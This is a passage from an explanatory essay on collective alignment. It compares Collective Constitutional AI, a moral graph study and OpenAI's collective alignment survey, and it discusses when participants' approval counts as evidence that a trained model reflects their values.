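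Klingefjord and colleagues collected opinions only about the graph, because no model had yet been trained on it. They say they did not know whether users would prefer such a model.

### Approving rules and approving answers

The comparison exercises imitated Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that did train a model and that Anthropic first described in 2023. Members of the public proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and the researchers turned the most widely supported ones into a constitution for training. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the project's four leaders did this conversion together. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the resulting model performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, but the process was a kind of majority rule.

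Participants had approved statements, some of which were too vague to exclude much. Klingefjord and colleagues list "The AI should always do the right thing" among the top statements from the process. People with opposite views on abortion could both vote for it and expect opposite answers. Even a more specific rule would not guarantee that the model followed it. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

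In OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey, more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible chatbot answers to the same prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and revised parts of the document where the two differed.

Collective Constitutional AI asked people to approve rules and used their votes to change a model, while OpenAI asked people to compare answers and used their choices to change its rules. A ranking of answers is harder to misread than a vote for a vague statement, because people can see what they are choosing. But OpenAI still had to infer a general rule from those choices and decide which disagreements to act on. In either case, the developer would have to show the changed model to the same people to find out whether they endorsed it.

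### When is approval evidence that a model is right?

People have special authority on what they value, but not on what a model will do. The shelter director's approval of his own rules is strong evidence that they reflect his values, because he had seen how they differed from the alternative on particular questions. Approval of a general description is weaker evidence. Before asking for approval, a developer could have people predict the model's verdicts on new cases, since those who predict badly don't yet know what they would be approving.

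The value of approval also depends on how easily people give it. Suppose a person is equally likely to be looking at a model of their own values or a stranger's, and people approve their own 89% of the time. If they approve a stranger's 80% of the time, an approval raises the probability that the model is really theirs only slightly:

0.89 / (0.89 + 0.80) ≈ 53%

If they approve a stranger's model only 20% of the time, the probability is 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.20), or about 82%. None of these studies included a stranger's model, so this probability can't be calculated for any of them. The same check would work for a moral graph if the researchers showed some participants their value in a deliberately wrong position.

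People can also approve of a good process regardless of the model it produces. In the moral graph study, 75% of participants said they had gained respect for the others, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. These benefits may help people accept a decision that goes against them. But participants reported them before anyone had trained a model, so their answers could not depend on how well it turned out.

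The developer could run a stronger test after training by showing the original participants how the model answers, including in cases where their own value lost. It could ask them again some weeks later, because people often change their minds about hard cases. The Christian participant could then read the model's advice to a Muslim user and decide whether the card had represented what the participant meant.
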